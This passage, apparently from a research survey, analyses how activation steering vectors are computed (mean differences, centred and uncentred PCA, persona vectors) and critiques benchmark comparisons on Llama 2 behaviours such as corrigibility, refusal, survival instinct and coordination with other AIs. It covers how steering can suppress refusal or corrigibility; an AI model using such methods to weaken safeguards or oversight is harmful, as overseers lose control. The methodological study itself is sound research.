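Adding more pairs can't raise the vector's similarity to the intended direction above 1/√5, or about 0.45. Its similarity to the text-length direction approaches 2/√5, or about 0.89. If the model responds equally to both directions, steering with this vector will mainly produce longer texts. With the difference in text length removed, 100 pairs are enough for an almost perfect vector.

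The vector also becomes stable, which can give false confidence. In the example, a vector from 100 pairs has a similarity of about 0.99 with one from 500 pairs, although neither points mainly towards the concept. Braun measured this stability for 36 datasets on the 7-billion-parameter Llama model. He drew random subsets of 15 to 150 pairs and compared their mean differences with the one from all 500. Most datasets passed a similarity of 0.9 at 100 pairs and 0.95 at 150. The subsets came from the same 500 pairs, which raises these figures a little. The experiment shows how many pairs it takes to average out random variation, but it can't detect a confound that all 500 pairs share.

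Braun's figures can also be used to estimate how unreliable a single pair is. If a dataset only just reaches 0.9 at 100 pairs, the formula implies that the random part of one difference is roughly five times as long as the part common to all pairs. One pair would then have a similarity of only about 0.2 with the final vector. This is consistent with the activation addition experiments, where a capital letter or a space could determine whether a pair worked, though they used a different model and a different kind of prompt.

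*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports that with more contrast examples, the raw difference between positive and negative activations became smaller, yet steering improved. The decomposition predicts both effects. Random variation makes a vector longer but no more useful, so the length of the vector in the example above falls from 3.7 to 2.3 between 1 and 100 pairs while its direction improves. Vectors from larger datasets also tolerated higher strengths before the text broke down, as expected of shorter, less noisy vectors.

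### Which designs cancel a confound

The average of the differences equals the average of all positive activations minus the average of all negative ones. As Braun points out, the vector is therefore the same however the positive and negative examples are paired. A feature cancels out if it is equally common and equally strong in both sets of examples, and otherwise it remains in the vector.

Both prompts in a CAA pair contain the same question, so any part of the activations that depends on the question alone, such as its topic, wording or length, cancels exactly, even with a single pair. Panickssery and colleagues say that this design isolates the behaviour and cancels other confounding variables, but it doesn't always cancel the effect of the answer letter. The letter differs within every pair, so its effect cancels only if A and B are the positive answer equally often. Let *q* be the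 vector for "the answer is B" as opposed to A. If B is the positive answer in 60% of the pairs, 0.6*q* − 0.4*q* = 0.2*q* remains in the mean. Choosing the letter at random for each of 290 pairs typically leaves about 0.06*q*, and an exact half-and-half split leaves none.

This matters because the letter is prominent in the activations. When Panickssery and colleagues plotted the activations in two dimensions, they could always tell the As from the Bs, but the behaviours separated only from about a third of the way through the layers. In the earlier post *Understanding and visualizing sycophancy datasets* (2023), Panickssery reported that steering with a sycophancy vector made the models more likely to pick A over B in neutral questions, and to agree with neutral statements. Panickssery recommended randomising the letters. Tan and colleagues did so, but the letter still affected how easily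 they could steer the answer to a question.

Balancing the letters doesn't remove the tendency to agree, because that tendency accompanies sycophancy whichever letter marks the sycophantic answer. A researcher can remove it by adding questions in which the sycophantic answer is to disagree. The post includes a recipe that would do this. Each invented user comes with one statement the user would support and one the user would dispute, and the model has to agree or disagree with each.

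Other features of the answers are harder to balance. In Braun's example of impatience, the immediate reward is 10 dollars and the delayed one is 100. The impatient option is always the smaller sum, since there would be no dilemma otherwise, so the vector may also contain a preference for small amounts. One of the refusal pairs contrasts a tip for getting past plagiarism checkers with the sentence "I cannot support acts of plagiarism." Only the refusal is in the first person. If most pairs in the set share this difference, averaging won't remove it, however many pairs are used.

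Some behaviours, such as backtracking in reasoning models, don't come in matched pairs. For these, Venhoff and colleagues subtract the average over the whole dataset from the average over the activations that show the behaviour. This gives a vector with the same direction as the ordinary mean difference. If a share *f* of the activations shows the behaviour, the overall average is *f* times the positive average plus (1 − *f*) times the negative one, so the subtraction gives the mean difference multiplied by 1 − *f*. The change in length doesn't matter, because Venhoff and colleagues rescale their vectors anyway. But without matched pairs, differences in topic don't cancel. If a model backtracks more often in spatial puzzles than in verbal ones, some of the content of spatial puzzles will remain in the vector. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) confirmed that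 unbalanced topics can spoil a vector centred on an overall average.

### Persona vectors

Many researchers now have language models write both the examples and the prompts that produce them. Chen and colleagues introduced the best-known version, persona vectors, in July 2025. These are mean differences for character traits such as sycophancy. Robertson, Zhu and colleagues write in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) that the aim was to avoid hand-written prompts and multiple-choice examples, which produced vectors that transferred poorly to open-ended text.

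The procedure starts from a short description of the trait. A language model uses it to write pairs of opposing system prompts (standing instructions, such as to flatter the user or to be candid) and questions that give the trait a chance to appear. The model to be steered answers every question under both instructions. *Persona Matters* (2026) follows this procedure with 20 questions and describes the next steps. A second model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for the intended trait and for coherence, and keeps only answers that score at least 50 on both. The researcher then averages the activations over all tokens of each answer, averages the results over the answers on each side, and subtracts one side's average from the other's. *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control* (September 2026) still builds its vectors in nearly the same way.

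Persona vectors avoid that confound because they have no answer letters. Both sides use the same questions, so the topics cancel, at least before filtering. If the scoring model discards the flattering answer to a question but keeps the candid one, that question's topic counts on one side only. Averaging over tokens keeps long answers from counting more than short ones, but if flattering answers are consistently longer or more enthusiastic than candid ones, those differences still become part of the vector. The procedure also works only if the model writes the requested answers. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) counts a trait as intractable if, for example, the model refuses to write the positive ones.

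Robertson and colleagues combined 5 prompt pairs with 100 questions, which gives 500 differences per trait, but these aren't 500 independent samples. Averaging reduces random variation from the questions by a factor of √100 = 10. It reduces variation from the wording of the prompts by a factor of only √5, or about 2.2, however many questions the researchers add. An odd phrase in one of the five prompts can therefore noticeably affect a vector computed from hundreds of answers. Using more prompt pairs would reduce this problem.

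*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026), a paper with several Anthropic authors, used a similar procedure on a much larger scale. Three models with 27 to 70 billion parameters played 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and gave 1,200 answers per role. The steering vector is the average activation of the model's ordinary answers minus the average over the roles it fully adopted, on the same questions. Subtracting this vector made the models more likely to take on other identities, as intended, but at larger strengths it often also made them write in a mystical, theatrical style. Averaging over so many roles should cancel most of what is peculiar to any one of them, but not a style that is more common in role-play than in a chatbot's ordinary answers.

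## The first principal component: how PCA finds or misses the concept

The mean difference keeps whatever the contrast pairs have in common. Principal component analysis (PCA) works on the same activation differences but finds the direction along which they vary most. Whether the software first subtracts the average of the differences often determines if this direction is the intended concept, but few papers mention this detail.

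In *Representation Engineering* (2023), Zou, Phan and colleagues introduced the version of PCA that later papers use as a baseline. They treat concepts, such as how happy a situation is, differently from functions, or things a model does, such as lying.

### How RepE computes its vector

For a concept, the procedure has five steps:

1. The researcher inserts each text into a template. For happiness, it starts with "Consider the happiness in the following scenario" and ends with "The happiness of the scenario is".
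2. The model reads the result, and the researcher records the activation at the last token, just before the model would name the amount.
3. The researcher pairs up the texts, by default at random, and subtracts one activation from the other. Between 5 and 128 pairs are usually enough.
4. PCA finds the direction along which the differences vary most, which is the first principal component.
5. The researcher uses labelled examples to decide which end of that direction means "more happiness".

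For a function, both texts in a pair contain the same statement. One begins "Pretend you're an honest person making statements about the world", and the other has "a dishonest person" instead. The researcher records the activations after every token of the statement, so a 20-token statement gives 20 differences.

The choice of token affects what the measurement picks up besides the concept. Zou and colleagues tested their happiness direction on prompts in which the user suggests an answer and then asks for the model's view. With activations read from the last token, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model identified the happier of two scenarios 79.2% of the time without the hint and 67.8% with it. With activations read from the word "happiness" in the template, accuracy fell only from 76.5% to 74.6%. The last token comes after the hint, so its activation can carry the user's opinion as well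 as the model's estimate. On science questions, however, the hint reduced the 70-billion-parameter model's accuracy more with the earlier token than with the last one.

On TruthfulQA, the small Llama 2 model picked the true answer 31% of the time when the answers were ranked by its own probabilities, and 55 to 59% of the time when the researchers scored them along a truthfulness direction. This result tests only reading the concept, not steering with it. For steering, Zou and colleagues warn that a fixed vector may be less effective because it ignores the input. They found "contrast vectors", computed for each input from two opposing prompts, to be significantly stronger. These need extra forward passes for every input, which is one reason to use the fixed vector as a baseline that takes less compute.

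### What PCA maximises

Let *d*₁, …, *d*ₙ be the activation differences and *m* their mean. For a direction *w* of length 1, the product *d*ᵢ·*w* measures how far difference *i* extends along *w*. Standard PCA chooses the *w* for which these *n* numbers have the largest variance. The covariance matrix

*S* = (1/*n*) Σᵢ (*d*ᵢ − *m*)(*d*ᵢ − *m*)ᵀ

contains the variance in every direction, and the variance along *w* is *w*ᵀ*Sw*.

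The formula subtracts *m* from every difference, which is called centring. According to its documentation, scikit-learn's *PCA*, a standard Python implementation, centres its input automatically. Users usually want this. For example, someone studying how height and weight vary together has no use for a component that points from zero to the average person. Kim and You (2023), in *PCA, SVD, and Centering of Data*, describe centring as a critical step that users often ignore or downplay.

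In steering, the mean can be the most important part of the data. If every difference is the positive activation minus the negative one, *m* is the mean difference, and centred PCA subtracts it before looking for a direction. In the earlier decomposition *d*ᵢ = *c* + *b* + *r*ᵢ, centring removes both the concept *c* and the systematic confound *b*, so PCA finds the direction in which the random variation *r*ᵢ is greatest.

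Without centring, PCA maximises the average of the squared numbers (*d*ᵢ·*w*)². An average of squares equals the variance plus the square of the average, so the quantity becomes

*w*ᵀ*Sw* + (*m*·*w*)² = *w*ᵀ(*S* + *mm*ᵀ)*w*

The extra term favours directions close to the mean difference. Its influence depends on the size of the mean relative to the variation around it. The data-analysis company Eigenvector (2020) gives an example in which the squared mean is 11.2 times as large as the variation. Without centring, the first component would probably point roughly along the mean.

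### A worked example

Suppose each difference has just two entries, (1, *t*). The first entry is the concept, which is 1 for every pair. The second is the topic, where *t* is positive as often as negative and averages to zero. The mean difference is then (1, 0), which contains only the concept.

If *t* is +0.5 or −0.5, the variance is 0.25 along the topic and 0 along the concept, because the concept entry is always 1. Centred PCA therefore returns the topic. Uncentred PCA uses the mean square, which is 1 along the concept and 0.25 along the topic, so it returns the concept. If *t* is +3 or −3, the variance and the mean square along the topic are both 9, so both versions return the topic.

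| Method | What determines the direction | *t* = ±0.5 | *t* = ±3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | *m* | concept | concept |
| Centred PCA, all differences positive minus negative | *S* | topic | topic |
| Uncentred PCA | *S* + *mm*ᵀ | concept | topic |
| PCA after subtracting each pair's midpoint | *S* + *mm*ᵀ | concept | topic |
| Centred PCA after randomly flipping signs | about *S* + *mm*ᵀ | concept | topic |

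The mean difference handles the second case because positive and negative topic contributions cancel. PCA squares these contributions, so −3 and +3 both become 9 and don't cancel. Adding more pairs therefore improves the mean difference, but uncentred PCA still returns the topic even with a million pairs.

The variants that keep the mean also become unreliable before they fail completely. Suppose *t* is ±0.9 and, by chance, 55 of 100 pairs have the positive value. The mean difference is (1, 0.09), which has a similarity of 0.996 to the concept. Uncentred PCA gives a similarity of only 0.93, because the concept and the topic are almost equally strong and the slight imbalance between positive and negative values is enough to mix them.

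Real activations have thousands of entries, and PCA's result depends more on the strongest single direction of variation than on the total variation. Braun's figures for Llama 2 suggested that the random part of a difference can be about five times as long as the part common to all pairs, which makes its squared length about 25 times as large. If all of this variation lay along one direction, such as topic, even uncentred PCA would miss the common part. If it were spread evenly over 100 perpendicular directions, the variation along each would be only about 0.25 times the squared length of the common part, and uncentred PCA would find the common part given enough pairs.

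### Three ways to keep the mean

The simplest remedy is to leave out the centring. *Dialz* (Siddique, Turner and Espinosa-Anke, 2025) describes a steering toolkit that uses PCA by default, with a formula that maximises the squared projections without subtracting a mean. Anyone who reimplemented this formula with scikit-learn's standard PCA function would get the centred version instead. In the first worked example, the centred and uncentred directions are at right angles.

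A second remedy is to subtract each pair's midpoint from its two activations. If *h*⁺ and *h*⁻ are the activations, the midpoint is (*h*⁺ + *h*⁻)/2, and the subtraction leaves *d*/2 for the positive text and −*d*/2 for the negative one. Each halved difference appears once with each sign, so the overall mean is zero and standard centring has no effect. The covariance matrix is (*S* + *mm*ᵀ)/4, and dividing by four doesn't change the direction PCA finds.

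Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025) include this method in their toolkit EasySteer as "Center PCA", alongside "Diff PCA", which uses the differences directly. The name "Center PCA" is confusing because the method centres each pair and so avoids the harmful centring of the differences. In their test on TruthfulQA, PCA beat the mean difference on one model and lost narrowly on another, but the results list only "PCA", so readers can't tell from the label which of the two calculations to repeat.

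The third remedy is to reverse the sign of a random half of the differences. The concept then contributes +1 to some and −1 to others, so it becomes variation that PCA can detect. Reversing a difference doesn't change its square, so the covariance is again about *S* + *mm*ᵀ. It equals this exactly only if the mean of all the differences after the reversal is zero, but with many pairs that mean is small.

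These details have affected published software. IBM's *Activation Steering* library accompanies a paper on making models refuse selected requests. According to its notes, the developers fixed a bug in PCA centring in July 2025. A month later they added a pairwise form of PCA and made it the default, so that users could get closer to the paper's results. A comparison that used an earlier version as its PCA baseline may therefore have tested a weaker vector than the paper did.

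### Does RepE have this problem?

The RepE paper's method largely avoids this problem. For functions, the input to PCA is (−1)ⁱ(*h*⁺ᵢ − *h*⁻ᵢ), which flips the sign of every second difference. For concepts, the random pairs have no fixed positive and negative sides. The happier scenario comes first in about half of them, so the mean of the differences is close to zero and centring removes almost nothing.

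Code adapted from the original for the safety toolkit panda-guard is consistent with this. *Source code for panda_guard.role.defenses.repe_utils.rep_readers* (2024) subtracts the mean and then calls scikit-learn's PCA, which subtracts it again to no effect. It accepts labels that record which text in each pair is the positive one, so the order can vary, but this part of the code doesn't shuffle anything itself. If the user supplies every pair in the same order, it computes the centred version that loses the mean.

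Someone rebuilding the method could easily miss the alternating signs. Zou and colleagues include them only as a factor in a formula, and the more detailed recipe in their appendix omits them. Even a description that sounds complete, such as "the first principal component of the differences between positive and negative examples", leaves out the step that keeps PCA from missing the concept.

With many randomly chosen pairs, PCA finds the same direction as it would in the unpaired activations, because the difference between two independently chosen texts has exactly twice the covariance of a single text. PCA therefore finds the happiness direction only if happiness is what varies most at the token where the researcher reads the activation. This explains why Zou and colleagues call the template crucial. Asking about the amount of happiness presumably makes the model represent that amount strongly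 at the last token, whereas the scenarios alone would also differ in setting, length and style. Pairs that match in everything but the concept remove these differences directly, and Zou and colleagues found that they can give better results.

### When centred PCA succeeds

Centred PCA finds the concept if the pairs vary enough in how strongly they show it. Suppose half of the differences have a concept entry of 0 and the other half have 2, while the topic entry is still ±0.5. The mean concept entry is still 1, but the variance along the concept is now 1, compared with 0.25 along the topic, so centred PCA returns the concept.

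In this situation, PCA can do better than the mean difference. Suppose the pairs also share the constant text-length confound of 2 from the earlier averaging example, which keeps the mean difference at a similarity of 0.45 to the concept. Centring removes the constant, so PCA returns the concept alone. This advantage disappears if the length difference varies from pair to pair by more than the concept does.

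Variation in the concept's strength probably explains why *repeng* (Vogel, 2024), a popular Python library, produces working vectors with centred PCA. The library computes a steering vector in under a minute. Vogel's blog post describes taking the differences between positive and negative activations and running PCA with a single component on them. The library's example uses the instructions to act "high on psychedelic drugs" and "sober from psychedelic drugs", followed by many different answer openings. With a coefficient of 1, the resulting vector made a model pitch a TV show as "a wild ride through a world of vibrant colors", and at −2.2 the pitch was about a serious young journalist.

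PCA may have found the concept here because an instruction to act high on drugs probably affects the next word much more after some beginnings than after others, which would create variation along the concept. If the instruction had added the same vector to every activation, centring would have removed it and the method should have failed. The example is a single prompt chosen to advertise the library, so it shows that the default method can work, but not how often.

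Rescaling the differences can remove this variation again. In the appendix of the RepE paper, each difference is normalised before PCA, presumably to length 1. For example, differences of (0.5, ±0.5) and (2.5, ±0.5) in equal numbers have variance 1 along the concept and 0.25 along the topic. At length 1 they become about (0.71, ±0.71) and (0.98, ±0.20), and the variance drops to 0.02 along the concept and rises to 0.27 along the topic, so centred PCA now returns the topic. With alternating signs, as in RepE, PCA still returns the concept, because the variance is 0.73 along the concept and 0.27 along the topic.

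Balancing the answer letters corrects the mean difference but can harm PCA, because it makes the letter a strong source of variation, like the topic in the worked example. If *q* is again the letter vector, the differences are *c* + *q* in half of the pairs and *c* − *q* in the other half. Their mean is *c*, as intended. However, centred PCA returns *q* if *c* is constant, and the other variants return *q* whenever *q* is longer than *c*. This could happen in Llama 2, where the letters are prominent in the activations, so the seven CAA behaviours are a demanding test for PCA.

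If B is the positive answer in every pair, centring removes both *c* and *q*. The variants that keep the mean return a direction close to *c* + *q* if the remaining variation is small. So neither balanced nor unbalanced letters suit every method, and a fair comparison between PCA and the mean difference has to report how the examples assign the letters.

### Choosing the sign

PCA can't determine whether adding the vector *w* will make a model more or less honest, because the variance along *w* is the same as along −*w*. Zou and colleagues call their method unsupervised because PCA itself uses no labels, but they need some labels to choose the sign. In one TruthfulQA experiment, they used 25 validation examples to choose both the sign and the best layer. For functions, the researcher already has the labels, since they know which prompt asked for honesty.

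Two rules are commonly used to choose the sign of the direction. The code in panda-guard projects both activations of each pair onto the direction, and reverses it if the positive one scores higher in fewer than half of the pairs. Xu and colleagues compare the average projection of all positive activations with that of all negative ones. The difference between these averages is *m*·*w*, so their rule chooses the sign that points towards the mean difference. The two rules can disagree. For example, if the positive text scores higher by 1 in nine pairs and lower by 20 in the tenth, the first rule keeps the direction but the second reverses it.

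If PCA has found the topic direction instead of the concept, neither rule can fix the result. In the example with *t* = ±3, the positive text scores higher in exactly half of the pairs. In a random sample, the sign depends on which topic value happens to be slightly more common. Repeating the procedure with new pairs may then produce a vector with the opposite effect, even though PCA has found the same line both times.

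The count is therefore a useful warning. A share near 50% means the direction doesn't distinguish positive examples from negative ones. A share near 100% is less informative because a systematic confound, such as a fixed answer letter, also produces it.

The sign of *w* matters only when the researcher adds the vector. Zou and colleagues also describe two operations that give the same result for *w* and −*w*. One removes the part of the activation that lies along the direction, and the other strengthens that part, whichever way it already points.

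### The repeng report

*Two bugs in repeng* (July 2026) describes a case in which the library's PCA method missed the intended concept completely. The developer, bamdad, kept the positive prompt fixed at "Tell me about oceans." and varied the negative prompt over a list of baseline words, which is a natural way to build a vector for a concept with no obvious opposite.

The algebra shows what goes wrong. Let *p* be the activation for the ocean prompt, *n*ᵢ the activation for the *i*-th negative prompt and *n̄* the average of the negatives. Each difference is *p* − *n*ᵢ, and their mean is *p* − *n̄*. Centring gives

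(*p* − *n*ᵢ) − (*p* − *n̄*) = −(*n*ᵢ − *n̄*)

The first component depends only on how the baseline words differ from one another, so replacing "oceans" with "volcanoes" in the prompt would give exactly the same line.

bamdad compared the library's vector with the first component of the negative activations alone and found an absolute cosine similarity of 1.000 at every layer. This follows from the algebra, so it doesn't depend on the model or the choice of words. The measurement confirms that the library centres the differences and takes the first component, as described.

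The report also compares vectors computed from two halves of the data. The PCA vectors had a similarity of only about 0.1 to 0.4, while the mean differences had a similarity of about 0.98. These figures come from one developer's experiment and depend on the data. The mean differences are so similar partly because both halves contain the same ocean activation, so any quirk of the prompt's wording in that activation affects both. The comparison is good evidence that this PCA vector is unreliable, but weaker evidence that the mean difference isolates the concept of oceans.

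bamdad limits the claim to fixed positive prompts and makes none about the library's usual examples, in which the positive texts vary as well. There the positive activations can contribute variation, so the exact cancellation doesn't apply. But the default method still subtracts the mean of the differences. Version 0.3.1 of the library had already added an alternative called "pca_center", which the changelog in Safety CLI's *Repeng* calls more accurate, while keeping the old method as the default. Its name suggests the midpoint method. With a fixed positive prompt, that method would recover a direction close to the mean difference as long as the mean was large compared with the variation among the negatives.

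The second bug was that the library didn't fix the random seed. For large inputs, scikit-learn can replace the exact calculation with a faster approximation that starts from random vectors, so the same data could give a different vector on each run. For strong concepts the difference was too small to notice, but for weak or abstract ones the vectors could point in clearly different directions, and bamdad measured similarities between runs of 0.52 to 0.90. According to scikit-learn's documentation, *sklearn.utils.extmath.randomized_svd*, a function for this kind of approximation, used a fixed seed by default until version 1.2. Code that calls it directly without setting a seed may therefore have stopped being repeatable after an update.

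The approximation is least stable when several directions have almost the same variance, because they are then hard to separate. Large differences between runs are therefore also a sign that no single direction stands out in the data. bamdad proposed switching to the exact calculation, which would make the vector repeatable but not a more accurate measure of the concept, since an exact calculation also returns the topic if the topic varies most.

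Computing the cosine similarity between the first component and the mean difference detects both kinds of failure in the worked example, where the similarity is zero whenever PCA returns the topic. This requires no further runs of the model because both vectors come from the same activations. The two vectors may still share a confound when the similarity is near 1. If it is near 0, they are quite different interventions, and "the arithmetic baseline" could refer to either.

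## Seven behaviours in Llama 2: the mean difference against PCA

In *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, Im and Li (2025) computed the mean difference and the first principal component from the same activations and tested which one steered the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat model better. They used the same kind of multiple-choice questions as Panickssery and colleagues. In the paper's February 2025 version, the mean difference beat PCA on all seven behaviours. But the PCA vectors were also much shorter, so it isn't clear how much of the gap comes from their direction.

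### Four vectors from the same answers

Im and Li computed four vectors for each behaviour:

- **Mean difference:** the CAA vector.
- **PCA of differences:** the first principal component of the activation differences, which they label RepE.
- **PCA of activations:** the first principal component of all the activations, positive and negative together.
- **Classifier:** the weights of a linear classifier trained to tell positive activations from negative ones, as in an earlier method called inference-time intervention.

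All four vectors came from the residual stream at layer 13. For each one, Im and Li tried multipliers from 0.5 to 3 on validation questions, kept the best, and tested it on held-out questions. They then did the same with negative multipliers. Three of the behaviours are new here, namely self-awareness, wealth seeking and one-boxing. Self-awareness means awareness of being an AI. One-boxing means taking only one of the two boxes in Newcomb's problem, a thought experiment in which a predictor has filled the boxes according to what it expects the player to do.

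The table gives the average probability, in percent, of the letter that matches the behaviour. Each cell shows this probability first with the vector added, then with it subtracted.

| Behaviour | Mean difference | PCA of differences | PCA of activations | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination with other AIs | 68.91 / 13.89 | 46.73 / 24.26 | 46.86 / 35.12 | 41.71 / 21.32 |
| Corrigibility | 85.74 / 24.33 | 64.32 / 51.49 | 63.93 / 63.06 | 79.45 / 37.14 |
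| One-boxing | 65.09 / 31.85 | 50.75 / 41.32 | 50.52 / 41.24 | 54.01 / 36.80 |
| Refusal | 87.52 / 23.26 | 64.46 / 63.02 | 64.90 / 63.65 | 79.19 / 48.72 |
| Self-awareness | 64.85 / 14.43 | 36.19 / 32.62 | 35.85 / 32.88 | 40.26 / 17.60 |
| Survival instinct | 61.65 / 22.05 | 54.53 / 33.70 | 54.77 / 33.58 | 43.10 / 34.48 |
| Wealth seeking | 63.82 / 28.21 | 53.71 / 44.23 | 53.89 / 44.09 | 55.82 / 35.87 |
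| Average gap between the two | 48.5 | 11.4 | 8.2 | 23.1 |

Im and Li don't report scores without steering, so the first numbers alone don't show whether PCA had any effect. The gap is more informative, because a vector with no effect would give the same score whether it was added or subtracted. By this measure, both PCA vectors had almost no effect on refusal, but they moved the survival instinct score by about 21 points.

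Using the unsteered scores from Panickssery and colleagues would be risky, even though they used the same model and layer. Their unsteered probability for refusal was 74%. Steering with the PCA vectors gave 63 to 65% in both directions, which suggests that the unsteered score in this experiment was around 64%.

### A theorem about distances

Im and Li explain the success of the mean difference with a theorem. Let *h*⁻ and *h*⁺ be the activations for the negative and positive answers to the same question. Adding a fixed steering vector *s* moves *h*⁻ to *h*⁻ + *s*. According to the theorem, setting *s* to the mean difference minimizes the average squared distance between *h*⁻ + *s* and *h*⁺.

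The proof is short. Let *d* = *h*⁺ − *h*⁻, let *m* be the mean of *d*, and let E stand for the average over all pairs. Then

E‖*d* − *s*‖² = E‖(*d* − *m*) + (*m* − *s*)‖² = E‖*d* − *m*‖² + ‖*m* − *s*‖²

Expanding the square also produces the term 2(*m* − *s*)·E(*d* − *m*), but this is zero because deviations from a mean average to zero. The first remaining term doesn't depend on *s*, and the second has its minimum, zero, at *s* = *m*. Im and Li get the same result by setting the derivative to zero.

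This follows from the fact that the mean minimises the average squared deviation. It holds for any set of paired vectors, even if the difference between them is a confound. In the earlier averaging example, the concept contributed 1 to every difference and text length contributed 2, so the mean difference was (1, 2) once the topics cancelled. A researcher would rather steer with (1, 0), which contains only the concept. That vector is worse by the theorem's measure because it increases the average squared distance by 2² = 4.

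A smaller distance between activations also doesn't guarantee the intended change in behaviour, because the later layers may respond strongly to a small shift in one direction and hardly at all to a large shift in another. The theorem doesn't separate direction from length either, since ‖*m* − *s*‖² depends on both. If the mean difference has length 8, a vector of length 3 in the same direction still leaves a squared distance of (8 − 3)² = 25.

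The measure also covers only negative activations, although in practice a researcher steers every answer. Im and Li therefore looked separately at questions on which the unsteered model already preferred the matching letter. For all seven behaviours, adding the mean difference lowered that letter's probability by 7 to 53 points, while adding the classifier vector raised it.

These losses are hard to reconcile with the main results. The loss for corrigibility was 44 points. PCA of activations, which had almost no effect on that behaviour, gave an accuracy of 62% in both directions, so the unsteered model probably preferred the corrigible letter on about 62% of questions. A 44-point loss across those questions would have limited the overall average to about 72%, but the table has 85.74%. The two results may come from different steering strengths. Im and Li don't specify the strength used in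 the separate test.

### PCA pointed the wrong way for corrigibility

For corrigibility, Im and Li also compared the directions without relying on steering scores, by plotting the positive and negative activations along each of the four vectors. The two groups separate clearly along the mean difference and the classifier vector, but not along the PCA of differences vector, because it is nearly perpendicular to the direction that separates them.

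Making such a vector longer would not help much. Suppose a PCA vector of length 1 has a cosine similarity of 0.1 to the mean difference. To move an activation 8 units along the mean difference, a researcher would need a steering strength of 80, which would also move the activation almost 80 units at right angles to the mean difference. The model's text would probably become incoherent before the steering reached that strength.

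Im and Li don't identify the direction that PCA found. It may be the answer letter, which is prominent in Llama 2's activations and varies a lot because the letters are balanced. For one-boxing, survival instinct and wealth seeking, the two PCA vectors changed the results by 9 to 21 points, yet their scores agree to within 0.3 points. The two vectors therefore probably have nearly the same direction. The answer letter would explain this, because it varies strongly both in the activations and in their differences.

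If A and B are the matching answer equally often in the test questions, the effects of a letter vector largely cancel in the average, so even a strong one could look weak. It could still produce a gap if the test questions were unbalanced or the unsteered model preferred one letter. Separate scores for questions where A matches and questions where B matches would show whether this happened.

The comparison probably doesn't test RepE as Zou and colleagues defined it, either. In Im and Li's idealised example, every difference is the same vector, and they point out that the differences then have no variance for PCA to capture. RepE avoids this problem by alternating the signs of the differences, but Im and Li's formula doesn't include that step.

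### PCA was also too weak

The PCA vectors had length 1, so with multipliers up to 3 they moved an activation by at most 3 units. The mean difference kept its original length, which Im and Li don't report, but their plots allow a rough estimate.

In the plots from Im and Li, the axis along the mean difference runs from about −60 to 60, while the axes along the PCA vectors cover only about 15 units. No direction of length 1 can have more variance than the first principal component of the activations, so the mean-difference axis must include the vector's own length, which must be several times greater than 1. The length can't be much above 11, because the averages of the two groups are separated on this axis by the length squared, and 11² = 121 is already about the full width of the axis.

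If the mean difference vector had a length of 8, for example, the multipliers would have produced pushes of 4 to 24 units, against 0.5 to 3 for PCA, so its weakest push would have been stronger than PCA's strongest. This estimate concerns only corrigibility, but the PCA vectors had unit length and a maximum multiplier of 3 for every behaviour.

So for corrigibility, PCA pointed the wrong way and was also too weak. For the other six behaviours, no plots show whether the direction, the strength or both were at fault. On survival instinct, PCA produced about half the gap that the mean difference did, with a push of at most 3 units in either direction. If the mean difference for that behaviour was about as long as for corrigibility, the PCA vector may have had at least as much effect per unit of length. A longer PCA vector might have produced a gap much closer to that of the mean difference,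 though possibly by acting on the answer letter.

The choice of layer may also favour the mean difference. All methods used the same layer, 13, but Im and Li chose it from experiments with the mean difference. PCA might have found the concept at another layer, where the letter accounted for less of the variation.

Length is a less convincing explanation for the classifier's lower scores. Im and Li found that the classifier's direction was similar to that of the mean difference, and they attribute its lower scores to its smaller scale. They set the classifier vector's length to the standard deviation of the activations along its direction. If two equally large groups have averages a distance *L* apart, the standard deviation along the line between them is at least *L*/2, even if the activations within each group don't vary. The classifier vector should therefore have been at least about half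 as long as the mean difference, and a multiplier of 3 would have made it at least about 1.5 times as long. Its length can explain the lower scores only if the mean difference worked best at multipliers above 1.5, and Im and Li don't say which multipliers they selected.

### Free-text answers

Im and Li also computed vectors from complete written answers instead of answer letters, using the activation at the last token. GPT-4 then scored the model's free-text answers to held-out questions. The table gives the average score with the vector added minus the average score with it subtracted.

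| Behaviour | Mean difference | Classifier | PCA of differences | PCA of activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination with other AIs | 0.22 | −0.10 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Corrigibility | 2.28 | 7.58 | −0.16 | 0.50 |
| One-boxing | 2.66 | 0.09 | −0.46 | 0.93 |
| Refusal | 0.40 | 0 | −0.04 | 0.08 |
| Self-awareness | 0.76 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Survival instinct | 0.89 | 1.46 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Wealth seeking | 0.44 | 2.52 | 0.12 | 0 |

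The mean difference came first on four behaviours and second to the classifier on the other three. PCA had little effect, but this test is even less fair to it than the first. The multipliers were fixed at 1 and −1, so the PCA vectors shifted the activations by only one unit. Such a small shift would probably produce scores near zero even in the right direction.

Vector length may also explain why the classifier did so much better here. Written answers presumably vary more at their last token than single-letter answers do. More variation along the classifier's direction makes its vector longer, so it could be longer than the mean difference instead of shorter. For corrigibility, adding and subtracting the classifier's vector gave scores of 7.82 and 0.24, compared with 7.04 and 4.76 for the mean difference.

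For refusal, the model scored 10 out of 10 when Im and Li added the mean difference vector and 9.6 when they subtracted it. With the classifier's vector, it scored 10 both times, and with the PCA vectors, it scored between 4.3 and 4.6. Subtracting a refusal vector should make a model more willing to answer, so the mean difference's win of 0.4 points is not evidence of successful steering. Possibly the vector damaged the text, and GPT-4 counted a useless answer as a refusal.

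The scores for wealth seeking are ambiguous too. GPT-4 is instructed to give 10 points for no interest in wealth, and Im and Li treat a higher score as better. If the positive examples showed a desire for wealth, as the name suggests, the classifier's 2.52 points would mean its vector worked backwards. The instructions for survival instinct are also reversed, but there the CAA vector is known to represent the absence of the instinct.

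### Matching the lengths

A fairer comparison would rescale every vector to the same length and then try the same wide range of strengths on each. The limits of the range would then matter less, as long as the best strength wasn't at the edge. In *LangFIR*, Wong, Sajjad and Siddique (2026) do part of this with vectors that determine which language a model writes in. They rescale their own vectors to length 1, multiply them by a strength, and use separate texts for tuning and for the final test.

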